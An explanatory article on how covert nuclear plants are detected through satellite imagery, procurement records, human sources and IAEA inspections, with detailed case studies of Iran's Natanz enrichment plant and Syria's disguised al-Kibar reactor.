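# Remote sensing and the discovery of covert nuclear programs

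## What a hidden nuclear program must build and how it can be found

A nuclear weapon needs several kilograms of plutonium or tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Neither occurs naturally in usable form, so a state that wants a bomb must build plants to make the material. Nearly all states have promised not to make it for weapons and must declare their nuclear plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. A plant that a state leaves out of its declaration is a covert facility. Foreign governments, opposition groups and inspectors have exposed several of these, including Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Remote sensing, which means measuring from a distance by satellite, aircraft or air-sampling station, often gets the credit, but whether it deserves it depends a good deal on what counts as finding a plant.

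### The two routes to bomb material

Both routes begin with natural uranium. About 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope (a variety of an element with its own atomic weight) that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. A state can separate the isotopes until it has uranium that is mostly uranium-235, or it can turn some of the uranium-238 into plutonium.

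A program that makes plutonium needs a reactor. A uranium-238 nucleus in the reactor fuel absorbs a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239. The chain reaction also heats the fuel, and operators must release that heat into a river, the sea or the air for as long as the reactor runs. At a reprocessing plant, workers behind heavy shielding then dissolve the used fuel and separate the plutonium chemically. Dissolving the fuel releases the gases inside it, including krypton-85, which is very hard to contain.

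The uranium route needs no reactor. A conversion plant first turns uranium concentrate into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when gently heated. The enrichment plant feeds this gas into centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin very fast. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. Pipes carry this richer gas to more centrifuges, which repeat the step. Another plant then converts the enriched gas to uranium metal.

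The IAEA's "significant quantity" is an adequate unit for describing how large such plants must be. The agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is uranium with a uranium-235 share of 20 per cent or more. The agency cautiously defines it as roughly the amount at which a bomb can no longer be ruled out, with an allowance for losses in processing. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, Moore (2025) objects to writers who treat it as the minimum for a weapon, and points out that the US Department of Energy works with 4 kilograms of plutonium. The agency also times its inspections so that nobody can divert a significant quantity between two visits, and Moore estimates that halving the plutonium figure would make inspections about twice as frequent.

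The US National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) estimates that a program making ten significant quantities a year would consume 40 to 80 tonnes of natural uranium annually. A plutonium program would need a reactor of about 250 megawatts of thermal power, which gives off as much heat as a small city. Enriching uranium would instead take on the order of 10,000 centrifuges, in a plant with some 10,000 square metres of floor space and a power supply of about 300 kilowatts, which is similar in size and power use to many large commercial buildings.

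A state seeking its first weapon can start with a program that makes far less than ten bombs' worth of material a year. If plants shrink in proportion to their output, which is only roughly true, one significant quantity a year takes a 25-megawatt reactor or about a thousand centrifuges, which would fit into a modest supermarket. The uranium supply is harder to hide, even at this scale. In an example from the National Academies, a plant that enriches uranium to 90 per cent turns 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, containing 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235, into 4 kilograms of product and 996 kilograms of depleted uranium. At that rate, one significant quantity takes close to seven tonnes of feed, nearly all of which the operators must then store as depleted uranium. Mines and ore mills are easy to see in satellite photographs, although a country with a legitimate uranium industry can explain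 them.

The two routes thus differ greatly in how much they expose. The National Academies call it "practically impossible" to hide plutonium production, because the reactor is large and because infrared sensors on satellites can pick up its waste heat. The argument from heat applies only to a reactor in operation. One under construction gives off none, and analysts have to recognise it by its shape or learn of it in some other way. A reprocessing plant might conceivably sit underground, but it still needs used fuel from somewhere. A centrifuge plant emits hardly anything. Any uranium hexafluoride that leaks out soon turns into compounds that also occur in nature, so that only particles with an altered share of uranium-235 betray the plant. (Some of the older weapon states enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, in plants so big and so hungry for electricity that nobody could overlook them.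 A state with access to centrifuges has no reason to build one.)

A state need not hide the whole chain. In one example from the IAEA's glossary, a state takes used fuel from its declared stock, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant, and uses a secret location only for the last step, conversion to metal. A large civil nuclear industry makes it easier to combine declared and secret sites in this way, and it also makes a secret plant's staff, purchases and emissions harder to detect.

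Once the material exists, the remaining work is harder to see and fairly quick. The National Academies judge that a state willing to accept safety and security risks could make the components and assemble the weapon in almost any large building. The IAEA estimates, for planning purposes, that turning plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into finished components takes seven to ten days. It allows one to three months if the plutonium is still inside used fuel, and three to twelve months if the uranium is below 20 per cent enrichment. These estimates assume that the necessary plants and the non-nuclear parts of the bomb are ready and tested. Because so little time remains to detect a program once it has the material, the search concentrates on reactors, reprocessing plants and enrichment plants.

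### What states must declare

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, five states count as nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Safeguards are the agency's system of accounting and inspection. The agreement covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control, whether or not the state has reported it. The state declares its stocks, reports changes in them and gives the agency the design of each nuclear plant.

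India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. The IAEA works there under agreements that cover only specified items, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. These countries have no duty to declare a secret reactor that the agreements don't cover, and it is not a covert facility in the strict sense, though outsiders would look for it in the same way.

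The duty to declare a new plant also has a deadline. Under the older rule, a state had to send the IAEA preliminary design information 180 days before it brought nuclear material into the plant, so it could lawfully build and equip the entire plant before telling inspectors. In 1992 the agency's Board of Governors approved a stricter version, which requires the information as soon as the state decides to build or authorises construction. The change took effect state by state, through exchanges of letters, so whether a half-built plant is already covert may depend on which version binds the state.

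On paper, the agreements covered all nuclear material in the country, but before the 1990s inspectors dealt mainly with the sites that states had declared, largely because of the rules on access. On a routine inspection they could visit only certain "strategic points" specified in the subsidiary arrangements to the agreement, where they compared the operator's books with their own measurements and looked for declared material that had gone missing. To go anywhere else, the agency needed a special inspection, which required consulting the state and getting its agreement to wider access. The agency also needed a reason to single out a particular place, and it could seldom find one in the accounts of a declared plant.

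After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered an extensive weapons program in Iraq. Annual inspections of the country's declared sites had almost entirely missed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (2017). In *Additional Protocol*, an overview of the reforms that followed, the IAEA acknowledges that Iraq and North Korea showed it was poorly equipped to deal with undeclared material and activities, though it had done well with declared ones.

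The reforms began in 1993. The agency could make some of them under existing agreements, and it began using satellite imagery and environmental sampling, which means testing surface wipes, soil, water or air for nuclear traces. The other reforms needed the consent of states, and in 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol. States that accept it report on their whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and describe every building on their nuclear sites. The IAEA's *Strengthening measures* also lists reporting on research that involves no nuclear material and on the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment, as well as the right to take environmental samples outside declared locations. Inspectors can normally demand access at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice for another building on a site where they are already working.

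These powers have limits. The protocol forbids the agency from checking a state's information "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors cannot use it to survey all the country's factories. A state that cannot give access to a location may try to satisfy the agency by other means or at a neighbouring place. The board must separately approve air sampling across a wide area. The protocol is also voluntary, and was in force with 141 states on 31 March 2023.

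It is hard to say how well the stronger system works. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds that the older safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared plants, and knows of no major failure where the Additional Protocol applies. But there have been few known attempts at serious violation, and an undiscovered plant would not be counted as a failure. According to Baker, the agency's suspicions tend to come from inspectors' analysis of their own limited information and from voluntary tips by national intelligence services, which have satellites and spies.

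### The means of collection

Overhead imagery (photographs and other images from satellites or aircraft) shows buildings, excavations, roads, fences and power lines. Intelligence services once had almost exclusive access to it, but the IAEA now buys it, as anyone can.

Thermal infrared is radiation that a surface gives off because it is warm. Analysts can use sensors that record it to estimate the surface's temperature, which may show that a plant is releasing heat.

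Effluent sampling tests for the gas, liquid or particles that a plant releases. Inspectors can take a sample from a wall inside the building. A station many kilometres downwind can also sample the air, but it is far less likely to detect anything.

Intercepted calls and messages from people who work for a program or sell to it may reveal a purpose, a name or a place that photographs don't show.

Purchasing records, such as orders, shipping papers and refused export licences, show who is buying the special equipment and materials that enrichment and reprocessing require. States pass some of this information to the IAEA.

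Human sources are agents, defectors, insiders and opposition groups, together with the documents and pictures they bring out. A secret program has many potential sources because it employs many people. South Africa's small bomb program reportedly employed about 1,000 people over its life, and the National Academies put the minimum for a completely clandestine effort at several hundred.

### Cue, location, identification and proof

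Discovering a covert nuclear site involves four steps, which can happen at different times and by different means, though accounts often treat them as one. The cue is the first information that tells analysts where to look or what to look for. Location means finding the site's position on a map. Identification means establishing what the site is, such as an enrichment plant rather than a munitions store. Proof is evidence good enough to convince people who have no reason to trust the discoverer, such as the governments on the IAEA's board, and it usually comes from inspectors on the ground.

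*How to Find a Hidden Nuclear Facility*, in The National Interest, treats detecting a plant and characterising it as separate tasks. It notes that searching a large country by satellite is difficult without leads, and that on-site sampling is possible only once someone has a site in mind. The National Academies similarly consider sampling highly effective at a suspected site but considerably less effective at finding an unsuspected one. A method that is almost useless for producing the first lead can therefore still provide excellent proof. Secrecy is another reason the first lead and the public evidence may differ. A government unwilling to reveal the agent or intercept that started its inquiry may instead release a commercial satellite photograph of the same building.

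Suppose a state installs centrifuges in a hall behind a tractor factory. A customs officer abroad wonders why a small trading company has ordered several hundred high-quality vacuum pumps, and reports the order, which starts an investigation. An intercepted call between the company and a haulier mentions a town. Analysts go through two years of satellite photographs of the town and settle on the hall, because it has a new power line and more ventilation than a warehouse would normally need. The photographs cannot show what is under the roof, but an engineer who has left the country provides a sketch of the machines. A year later inspectors get in and wipe a duct, and a laboratory finds particles of highly enriched uranium in the sample.

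Satellite imagery therefore supplied the location, while the cue, the identification and the proof came from other sources. Satellites had photographed the hall since construction began, but for two years nobody had a reason to look at the pictures. If the customs officer had let the pumps through, the pictures might have stayed in the archive. If the state had instead dug its hall into a bare hillside, an analyst on a routine check of the region might have noticed the spoil heap first, and imagery would have supplied the cue too.

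## Satellite photographs of buildings: Natanz

Natanz, a town in central Iran, is the best-known case of private analysts recognising a secret enrichment plant in a commercial satellite photograph. A small research institute in Washington published the picture in December 2002, and ten weeks later inspectors saw centrifuges at the site. Pabian (2015), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, calls the work trailblazing. But an opposition group had already announced the site's approximate location, and American intelligence agencies may have been watching it for a year. The photograph's own contribution depends on how much an analyst can learn from such an image.

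### What an analyst can make out

The resolution of an image is the size of the smallest features on the ground that an analyst can tell apart. In a digital image, it is roughly the width of ground that one pixel covers. Small improvements matter because halving the width of a pixel puts four times as many pixels on the same object. An ordinary car covers about eight pixels at one-metre resolution and about ninety at 30 centimetres.

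The resolution of American spy satellites improved from 12 metres in the early 1960s to better than 61 centimetres in the systems that flew into the 1980s. Civilian satellites were decades behind, and most experts in 1990 doubted that the US government would ever let companies sell images sharper than two metres. By 2015 the sharpest commercial satellite had a resolution of 31 centimetres. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) reports that several companies now sell images at 25 centimetres or better, which is sharp enough to see people.

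| Resolution | Satellite | What an analyst can make out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | Landsat 1 (1972) | Large cities, airports, ports, transport routes | Pabian |
| About 1.8 m | Declassified American spy satellites | Major nuclear plants, and whether they are operating | Pabian |
| About 1 m | Ikonos (in service by 2000) | An aircraft on a runway, but not its type | Korda |
| About 50 cm | GeoEye-1 (2008) and later satellites | Hikers' tracks in snow | Pabian |
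| 31 cm | WorldView-3 (2014) | Saloon cars as distinct from estates; vents on buildings; manhole covers | Pabian |

An analyst starts with simple properties such as size, shape, texture and shadow. Software can measure a building directly. The satellite usually looks almost straight down, so a reactor dome and a water tank both appear as flat discs, and the analyst uses their shadows to work out their heights. The analyst then looks for the combination of features that a particular industrial process requires. Coal-fired and nuclear power stations both have generator halls, cooling systems and switchyards, but only the coal-fired station has black heaps of fuel beside long conveyors. A uranium ore mill has round settling tanks and a pile of waste.

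Satellite photographs usually reveal less about a plant that a state wants to hide. A security fence shows that the owner values what is inside, but arms depots have fences too. The floor area of a hall limits how many machines it can hold. Burial is expensive and suggests that the owner fears an air attack. The power supply is of little help in identifying a centrifuge plant, which draws about as much power as a large commercial building. Ventilation is somewhat more useful, because a reprocessing plant needs a stack to disperse its gases, whereas a centrifuge hall mainly needs air-conditioning to keep its temperature steady.

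The analyst infers the best explanation for these features, which is much weaker evidence than a measurement. Pabian wants every conclusion graded as "suspect", "possible" or "probable", in rising order of confidence, because readers will take an ungraded one as certain. He also wants confirmation from another source, since the state being observed may be using camouflage or decoys. He cites past mistakes. A magazine printed a picture of a livestock pen as India's 1998 nuclear test site. What looked like a reactor foundation in Iran belonged to a round hotel. A suspected centrifuge plant at Hakasa in Syria turned out to be a cotton-spinning mill. This last mistake is relevant to Natanz because spinning mills and centrifuge plants are both big closed halls full of identical machines, and the roof hides which kind of machine is inside.

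### Searching a country and studying a site

Satellite images that cover more ground generally show less detail. One Landsat frame covers a square 185 kilometres on a side, but even the newer Landsats have pixels 15 to 30 metres wide. In 2015 DigitalGlobe, the American company whose archive contained the Natanz picture, charged as little as $350 for 25 square kilometres of detailed archived imagery. Covering Iran's roughly 1.65 million square kilometres once at that price would have cost about $23 million, and somebody would then have had to examine 66,000 squares of that size. Analysts therefore use coarse or free images to pick a place and buy detailed ones to study it.

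In 2014, Iranian news reported that the head of the country's atomic energy organisation had visited a nuclear waste store under construction near the town of Anarak. Because an official had named the town, it was easy to search the surrounding area in Google Earth and find a candidate, a building 75 metres by 25 with a newly paved access road and a separate entrance post. Older images showed construction under way by October 2011, and a $10 image from a phone app gave a more recent view. DigitalGlobe's catalogue also contained a series of images from early 2014 onwards, all centred on exactly that spot, and Pabian infers that others had taken an interest in the site before the news report appeared.

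Researchers can find a site without a place name if it looks distinctive enough from above, but the roof of a centrifuge plant does not. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists used a short clip from Chinese state media to find a missile training area where crews were building silos under inflatable domes, like the ones that cover tennis courts in winter. The domes were there partly to hide the silos from satellites. Korda and other researchers then looked for the same domes elsewhere in northern China, using satellite images alone. Within a month in 2021 they had found three more fields, with room for 320 silos.

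Images from different dates reveal more than a single picture because each stage of construction exposes something that the next stage covers. The pit shows how deep the building will go, and the bare walls show its layout until the builders put on the roof and, at a buried plant, spread earth over it. An analyst who wants to see inside needs an image from the right months, and in 2002 getting one took luck. Two years earlier, only one commercial satellite offered a resolution better than two metres, and a single archived image cost $3,000 to $4,000.

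By 2015 there were nearly 30 such satellites. Planet Labs, an American company, had also launched 101 very small ones, intending to photograph the entire planet every day at a resolution of three metres. Korda writes that large fleets can now do this at 50 centimetres, but that would be such a large advance that the claim needs confirmation. Radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, have improved too. Software can compare two radar passes over the same ground and detect where heavy vehicles have disturbed a track in between, even if an ordinary photograph shows only a road. If a state digs a large pit today, satellites will probably photograph it.

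### From a press conference to a centrifuge plant

On 14 August 2002 Alireza Jafarzadeh, the Washington representative of the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), told reporters about two secret nuclear projects, at Natanz and at Arak. The NCRI, an exiled opposition group, said the information came from its own research and from the command inside Iran of the People's Mojahedin, the militant movement it belongs to.

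Hardly any of the detail in Jafarzadeh's prepared text, *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects* (2002), could have come from a satellite. The site lay on the old road from Kashan to Natanz, across from a village called Deh-Zireh, 40 kilometres south-east of Kashan. Two construction companies had begun work two years earlier, under cover of a project to stop the spread of deserts. A front company called Kala-Electric, for which Jafarzadeh had a street address in Tehran, handled the equipment. He also knew of a quarrel between the atomic energy organisation and the governor's office in Kashan, which knew nothing about the project, and of a deputy provincial governor who had come to visit and could not get in.

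Jafarzadeh correctly described Arak as a heavy-water project (heavy water is used in one type of reactor that is well suited to making plutonium), but he called Natanz only a "nuclear facility" and did not say what it was for. Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002), a press report from the next day, reports that the group's officials described a nuclear fuel production plant and research laboratory. The National Council of Resistance of Iran's *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002), dated 1 December, also gives the purpose as producing nuclear fuel. In the usual sense, a fuel plant makes uranium into pellets and rods for a reactor and cannot produce material for a bomb. Enrichment is one step in making most reactor fuel, so the description was perhaps vague rather than false, but it left out the reason for concern, which was that an enrichment plant can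 produce bomb material.

The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a research group in Washington, used the NCRI's directions to find an image of the site from 16 September 2002 in DigitalGlobe's archive. DigitalGlobe's satellite at the time had a resolution of about 60 centimetres. On 12 December, the day CNN broadcast the story, ISIS released *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*. ISIS thought the site was unlikely to hold a fuel fabrication plant but "possibly" held an enrichment plant, and that gas centrifuges were the most likely method given the nature of the buildings. On Pabian's scale, "possibly" means middling confidence, which was about right given what the image showed.

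The institute published a fuller account of the visible evidence three months later. *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2003) describes two very large halls below ground level, each about 190 metres by 170. A third underground building next to both, of about 7,700 square metres, would serve them. The halls still lacked roofs in September, so the photographs showed their very thick walls. A road ran down into the excavation, and the shape of its entrance tunnel would stop a bomb from flying straight in.

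Above ground, a separate high-security enclosure held six white-roofed buildings. Their roofs had no exhausts, skylights or other openings, and each pair of buildings had its own air-conditioning system. A fence surrounded the whole site. In a second image, from February 2003, the service building had most of its roof, the road down to the halls was mostly underground, and cranes and cement trucks were at work on top of the halls. An analyst with only the second image would have known much less about the interior.

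These features are strong evidence against a fuel fabrication plant, which would have little need for six hectares of bomb-resistant floor. The closed roofs are hard to reconcile with reprocessing. Centrifuges are therefore the best explanation, but mostly by elimination, and an underground munitions works could have had the same fence, walls and tunnel. Arak was easier to identify because a heavy-water plant has tall towers (48 metres, according to the NCRI) that stand in the open and cannot be put under a roof.

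ISIS relied on more than the picture. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA to Visit Two 'Secret' Nuclear Sites in Iran*, the institute attributed its conclusion about Arak to photo interpretation, but its conclusion about Natanz to the image and "other sources", which it did not name. If one of those sources had already told ISIS that Iran was building a centrifuge plant, the photograph confirmed someone else's identification. The fuller account of March 2003 can't show whether this happened, because inspectors had been inside by then. In it, Albright and Hinderstein label one white-roofed building a pilot plant and others centrifuge assembly workshops, which no one could have determined from the roofs.

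The image did allow a rough estimate of scale. Two halls of some 32,000 square metres each give a little over 60,000 square metres. Albright and Hinderstein allow about one square metre per centrifuge, with some space left over, and arrive at roughly 50,000 machines. They then assume that each machine does up to 5 separative work units (SWU) a year, the SWU being the measure of how much enrichment work a plant does:

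50,000 centrifuges × 5 SWU = 250,000 SWU a year

Iran had announced plans for 6,000 megawatts of nuclear power, which would need about 600,000 SWU a year. The plant could have supplied about two-fifths of the fuel for those reactors, which fits a civil purpose. But Albright and Hinderstein estimate that 10,000 SWU a year, or 4 per cent of the plant's capacity, is enough for three bombs. The halls were therefore consistent with either a civil or a weapons program, and a sharper picture would not have helped to tell which it was.

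The floor area gives no clue to the quality of the machines either. The Wisconsin Project, a group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, cites a media report that Iranian data implied six or seven SWU per machine, while the IAEA thought the true figure could be 12 to 14. On the higher estimate the halls could have met all of the planned demand. (The first machines that Iran went on to run in large numbers did much worse than any of these figures.)

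The photograph's most immediate effect was on what governments could discuss. In August a State Department spokesman had refused to comment on the NCRI's claims because they involved intelligence matters. On 13 December, the day after ISIS published, his colleague Richard Boucher discussed the site at some length. In the *Briefing by Spokesperson Richard Boucher on Developments in Iran's Nuclear Program* (2002), he cites commercial imagery of a service road and perhaps three large structures below ground level, some of them already partly covered with earth. This imagery let him accuse Iran of burying a secret plant without disclosing anything from American government satellites. An Iranian government spokesman replied that Natanz "is not under the ground", according to the Associated Press (2002), a claim that anyone with the September image could check.

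Boucher said that Iran had probably never intended to declare the plant, but no image could establish this. Iran had refused the stricter reporting rule of 1992, and the older 180-day rule still allowed it to build without telling the inspectors. In September 2002 it had also told the agency that it was building new fuel-cycle facilities, though it gave no technical details. Natanz was therefore secret in December 2002, but it was not yet a covert facility in the strict sense.

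Iran postponed the inspectors' visit from December to February. On 21 February 2003 senior IAEA officials saw about 160 centrifuges connected in the pilot plant and parts for another thousand. None of the machines contained uranium. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, reported in March that the pilot plant was nearly ready to operate and that a much larger plant was under construction. The visit confirmed what the satellite image had made plausible, and Iran did not dispute it.

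### The dispute over who knew first

According to the public record, a human source prompted the search and gave a rough location, a commercial image showed the exact site and helped to identify the plant, and inspectors supplied the proof. Jeffrey Lewis, a non-proliferation scholar, thinks this record leaves out the real beginning. In *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), on the blog Arms Control Wonk, he argues that American intelligence had watched Iran dig the pits and had told the IAEA about them, and that somebody then leaked the information to the NCRI, which got the details wrong.

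His main evidence is an article of 23 December 2002 by Mark Hibbs in the trade newsletter *Nuclear Fuel*. Western officials told Hibbs that for about a year American intelligence agencies and national laboratories had been "hardening suspicions" of an enrichment plant at Natanz. These suspicions were based partly on high-resolution reconnaissance imagery and supported by information on Iran's purchases. The officials said that about six months before the article, the IAEA had received a limited amount of this material, including the exact coordinates of Natanz and Arak. The IAEA then assigned a handful of its staff in Vienna to study commercial satellite photographs of both places.

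Six months before the article would put the briefing in late June. The NCRI held its press conference on 14 August, a little over four months before the article. Hibbs's sources would have had to be quite careless with dates for the briefing to have come after the press conference. Their account is also more credible because it predates the failure to find nuclear, chemical or biological weapons in Iraq, which gave the agencies a strong motive to advertise their successes. Still, the officials are anonymous, and nobody outside government has seen the images or the purchasing records.

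ElBaradei's statements about when the IAEA learned of the site conflict. The Associated Press reported in mid-December that he had known for six months, having learned of it three months before Iran notified him in September. According to the IAEA, he said at a briefing on 13 December that the news had "not come as a surprise" and cited six months of discussions with Iran. On the same day, in CNN's *Interview with Mohamed ElBaradei* (2002), he said that the agency had "come to know about them in August", that it had bought satellite imagery that identified the sites, and that he had raised the matter with Iran's atomic energy chief in September.

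He may have meant a tip in June and images that confirmed it in August. Both statements would then be true, and this would fit Hibbs's account well. He may also have spoken loosely on one of the occasions. If August is right, he could have meant the days before the press conference or the days after it. If he meant the days after, the NCRI might have been the agency's source.

American officials later maintained that they had already known about Natanz, but they gave few dates. Colin Powell, then secretary of state, said in March 2003 that the United States had given the IAEA intelligence about the site, but the Arms Control Association notes that he did not say when. In 2004 George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, called it "flat wrong" to claim that Natanz had surprised the agencies. In 2005 officials told *Newsweek* that classified reports based on other sources had contained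 all of the NCRI's major revelations before it made them public. The Washington Institute, a think tank, likewise wrote in 2003 that intelligence services had known about some of the secret sites long before August 2002. American agencies therefore probably knew about Natanz before the NCRI revealed it, though it is somewhat less certain that they had told the IAEA by then.

The claim that the NCRI got its information from a government has much weaker support. Lewis asserts a leak without naming the leaker or producing a document. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 2011 only that Israeli intelligence was widely believed to have passed on the evidence. Lewis seems to take the error about fuel production as a sign of second-hand information. But the same error could just as easily have come from someone who worked for one of the construction companies or the front company, and who knew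 the address and the office quarrels but had never seen a centrifuge. By Hibbs's account, the Americans had precise coordinates and a good idea of what the plant was for. The NCRI had the name of a village and was wrong about the type of plant. A leaker might have held back the better details, or the group might have had its own sources. No public evidence settles which.

Hibbs's sources mention both imagery and procurement data, but his account does not establish whether a picture of the excavation started the American inquiry or whether a purchase or an agent led analysts to look for one. The records that would settle this remain classified, including the dates of the first American images of the site, the procurement reports, and whatever the United States told the IAEA. Lewis attributes the agencies' silence to their reluctance to reveal how they knew, and he suspects that they had an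 agent. He cites *The One Percent Doctrine*, in which the journalist Ron Suskind reports that American intelligence recruited Urs Tinner in the 1990s. Tinner belonged to the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology, and the Americans left him in place to identify its customers. The NCRI dates the start of construction at Natanz to around 2000. If Tinner had named Iran before then, analysts would have known to look for a centrifuge plant before excavation began.

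## A disguised reactor building: al-Kibar in Syria

American agencies have never published how their inquiry into Natanz began, but they have described in some detail their search for al-Kibar, a reactor that Syria was building in its eastern desert. On 24 April 2008, seven months after Israeli aircraft destroyed the building, unnamed officials told reporters what they had known and when. The transcript, *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), is not a neutral source, because the officials hoped that publicity would put pressure on Syria, North Korea and Iran. They also refused to discuss how they had obtained their information, so outsiders cannot verify the order in which the clues arrived. However, inspectors checked the conclusion about the building in 2026.

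### From contacts to a building

In 2001 American agencies learned of dealings between North Korean nuclear organisations and senior Syrian officials. This helped analysts understand older reports that had puzzled them, and they came to date the cooperation from about 1997. By 2003 they judged that it was probably nuclear, because of who was taking part. Senior staff from Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear centre, had visited Syria several times before 2001. The agencies assumed that the work was in Syria, but they did not know where it was or what it involved.

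The officials also said that in 2002 North Koreans were buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria and looking for a part that fits a gas-cooled reactor. Analysts who understood these orders at the time would have had a good hint about the type of plant, but the officials did not say when the agencies learned of the orders.

In 2005 the agencies received indications of a joint project in the Deir ez-Zor region, again without an exact location. This made overhead imagery useful, because the province covers less than a fifth of Syria and is mostly empty. Analysts searched images of the region and found a large unidentified building at a remote site near the Euphrates.

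The American agencies then searched their archive for images of the building at an earlier stage. They believe that construction began in 2001, but all their high-quality images showed a building that was already complete on the outside. They had nothing like the satellite image of Natanz, which was taken by chance before the underground halls had roofs.

### What the disguise hid

The building contained a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor. Graphite slows the neutrons so that the reactor can run on natural uranium, and carbon dioxide carries away the heat. North Korea has a reactor of the same type at Yongbyon, which the officials considered similar in size and capacity. Analysts knew well what the Yongbyon reactor looked like from above.

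Syria hid the resemblance by putting thin curtain walls and a light false roof around the finished main reactor hall, which turned a recognisable profile into a plain box. The building stood in a canyon, and an earth mound blocked the view from the canyon floor. *Extensive Camouflage Dupes Experts* (2008), a post on a military blog, reproduces a Washington Post summary of a report by ISIS, the institute that had published the Natanz photograph. According to ISIS, the building looked small and shallow because much of it was underground, in chambers tens of metres deep that had room for the reactor, a water tank and pools for used fuel.

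The cooling system should have been the best clue, because a reactor has to release its heat. Yongbyon had a squat cooling tower at the time. At al-Kibar, pumps were to lift water from the Euphrates through pipes in the canyon to an underground tank, and a separate pipeline would return the hot water to the river. Little of this was visible in satellite images except a pump house, which is also common on farms. ISIS thought that Syria had also buried the electrical lines in trenches. There was no turbine hall or switchyard to hide, because the reactor was not meant to generate electricity. It had also never run, so there was no heat to measure.

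The missing stack misled at least one specialist. A reactor of this type needs a tall chimney to vent slightly radioactive carbon dioxide well above the ground. James Acton, a physicist who works on nuclear policy, had argued that a reactor without one could not be close to completion. In *Syria's Short Stack* (Acton, 2008), he admits he was wrong. American experts had told ISIS that the air intakes were behind louvres along one wall, and that Syria could have pushed a pipe or short stack through the false roof once the reactor was running. Acton noted that workers would have breathed any gas that a short stack failed to disperse.

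ISIS had been cautious too, even though it knew that Israel had just bombed something. Albright and Brannan (2007), in *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria*, searched a commercial image of a large stretch of the Euphrates, taken on 10 August 2007. They found a tall building about 780 metres from the river, with a pump station on the bank, and wrote that it "may house a reactor under construction". According to Fox News' *Satellite Images Show Syrian Facility Resembling N. Korean Nuke Reactor*, they noted a likeness to Yongbyon but thought construction was not far enough along for a definite comparison. If the American officials are right, the outside was finished by early August and needed no more work before the reactor could start, so the disguise had made a nearly complete reactor look like an early building site. Other experts doubted that it was a reactor at all. According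 to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nuclear security group, they included the non-proliferation specialist Joseph Cirincione.

All these people had good reasons to expect a stack, a cooling tower and power lines, but they mistakenly treated the absence of these features as evidence against a reactor. It is only weak evidence when a site's owner is trying to deceive people studying satellite images, because the owner knows which features they look for and will remove as many as possible. American analysts did not make this mistake, but they could not identify the building from its image either.

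### Photographs from the ground

In the spring of 2007 the Americans acquired several dozen photographs taken with a handheld camera inside and outside the building at different stages of construction. One showed the steel liner of a reactor vessel before installation, covered in small pipes that would carry cooling water to protect the surrounding concrete. Another showed the liner in place. A third showed the top of the vessel before workers poured concrete around a pattern of upright tubes for control rods and for loading fuel. The arrangement closely resembled the one at Yongbyon. A warehouse or a waterworks has no use for such tubes, so the photographs left very little doubt that the building was meant to house a reactor.

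The photographs did not show where the reactor was. They could have come from North Korea, or somebody who wanted Syria bombed could have forged them. The *Background Briefing* describes how analysts compared the outdoor photographs with the overhead images and found that the windows, doors and holes in the walls matched. For the indoor photographs, they worked outwards from a crawlspace near the reactor to a wall, then to the wall's windows, and then to a ventilation duct that left the building through one of them. The overhead image showed a duct coming out of the same window. Some of the outdoor photographs were taken before the curtain walls went up and showed the building's original profile.

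The satellite image and the handheld photographs were conclusive only together. The photographs showed what was inside the building but not where it was, which had to come from the satellite image. A forger would have had to produce an interior that matched, window by window, the exterior visible to American satellites. Outsiders cannot repeat the whole comparison because the officials showed the press only some of the photographs.

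Analysts had made a computer model of the reactor from the photographs. On 10 October 2007, a month after the air strike, Syria blew up the rest of the building, which exposed the parts made of heavily reinforced concrete. Satellite images then showed the reactor vessel, the shielded rooms for the heat exchangers and what was probably the pool for used fuel, all in the same places as in the model. This was a further check on the photographs, because whoever supplied them had no control over what the demolition would uncover.

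The American officials would not say who had obtained the pictures, only that "we acquired the photos" and that they exchanged intelligence with partners. Most published accounts credit Israel. Bowen, Dover and Goodman, in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, write that Israel told Washington about the site before the attack. Citing a book by the journalists Dan Raviv and Yossi Melman, they say that Israel reportedly discovered the reactor by reviewing old intelligence after it had missed Libya's purchases of centrifuge technology. *The Destruction of Al-Kibar* (Oleson, 2019) likewise traces Israel's concern to December 2003, when Libya gave up its program. This plausibly explains how Israel became suspicious, but not how anyone got photographs of the inside.

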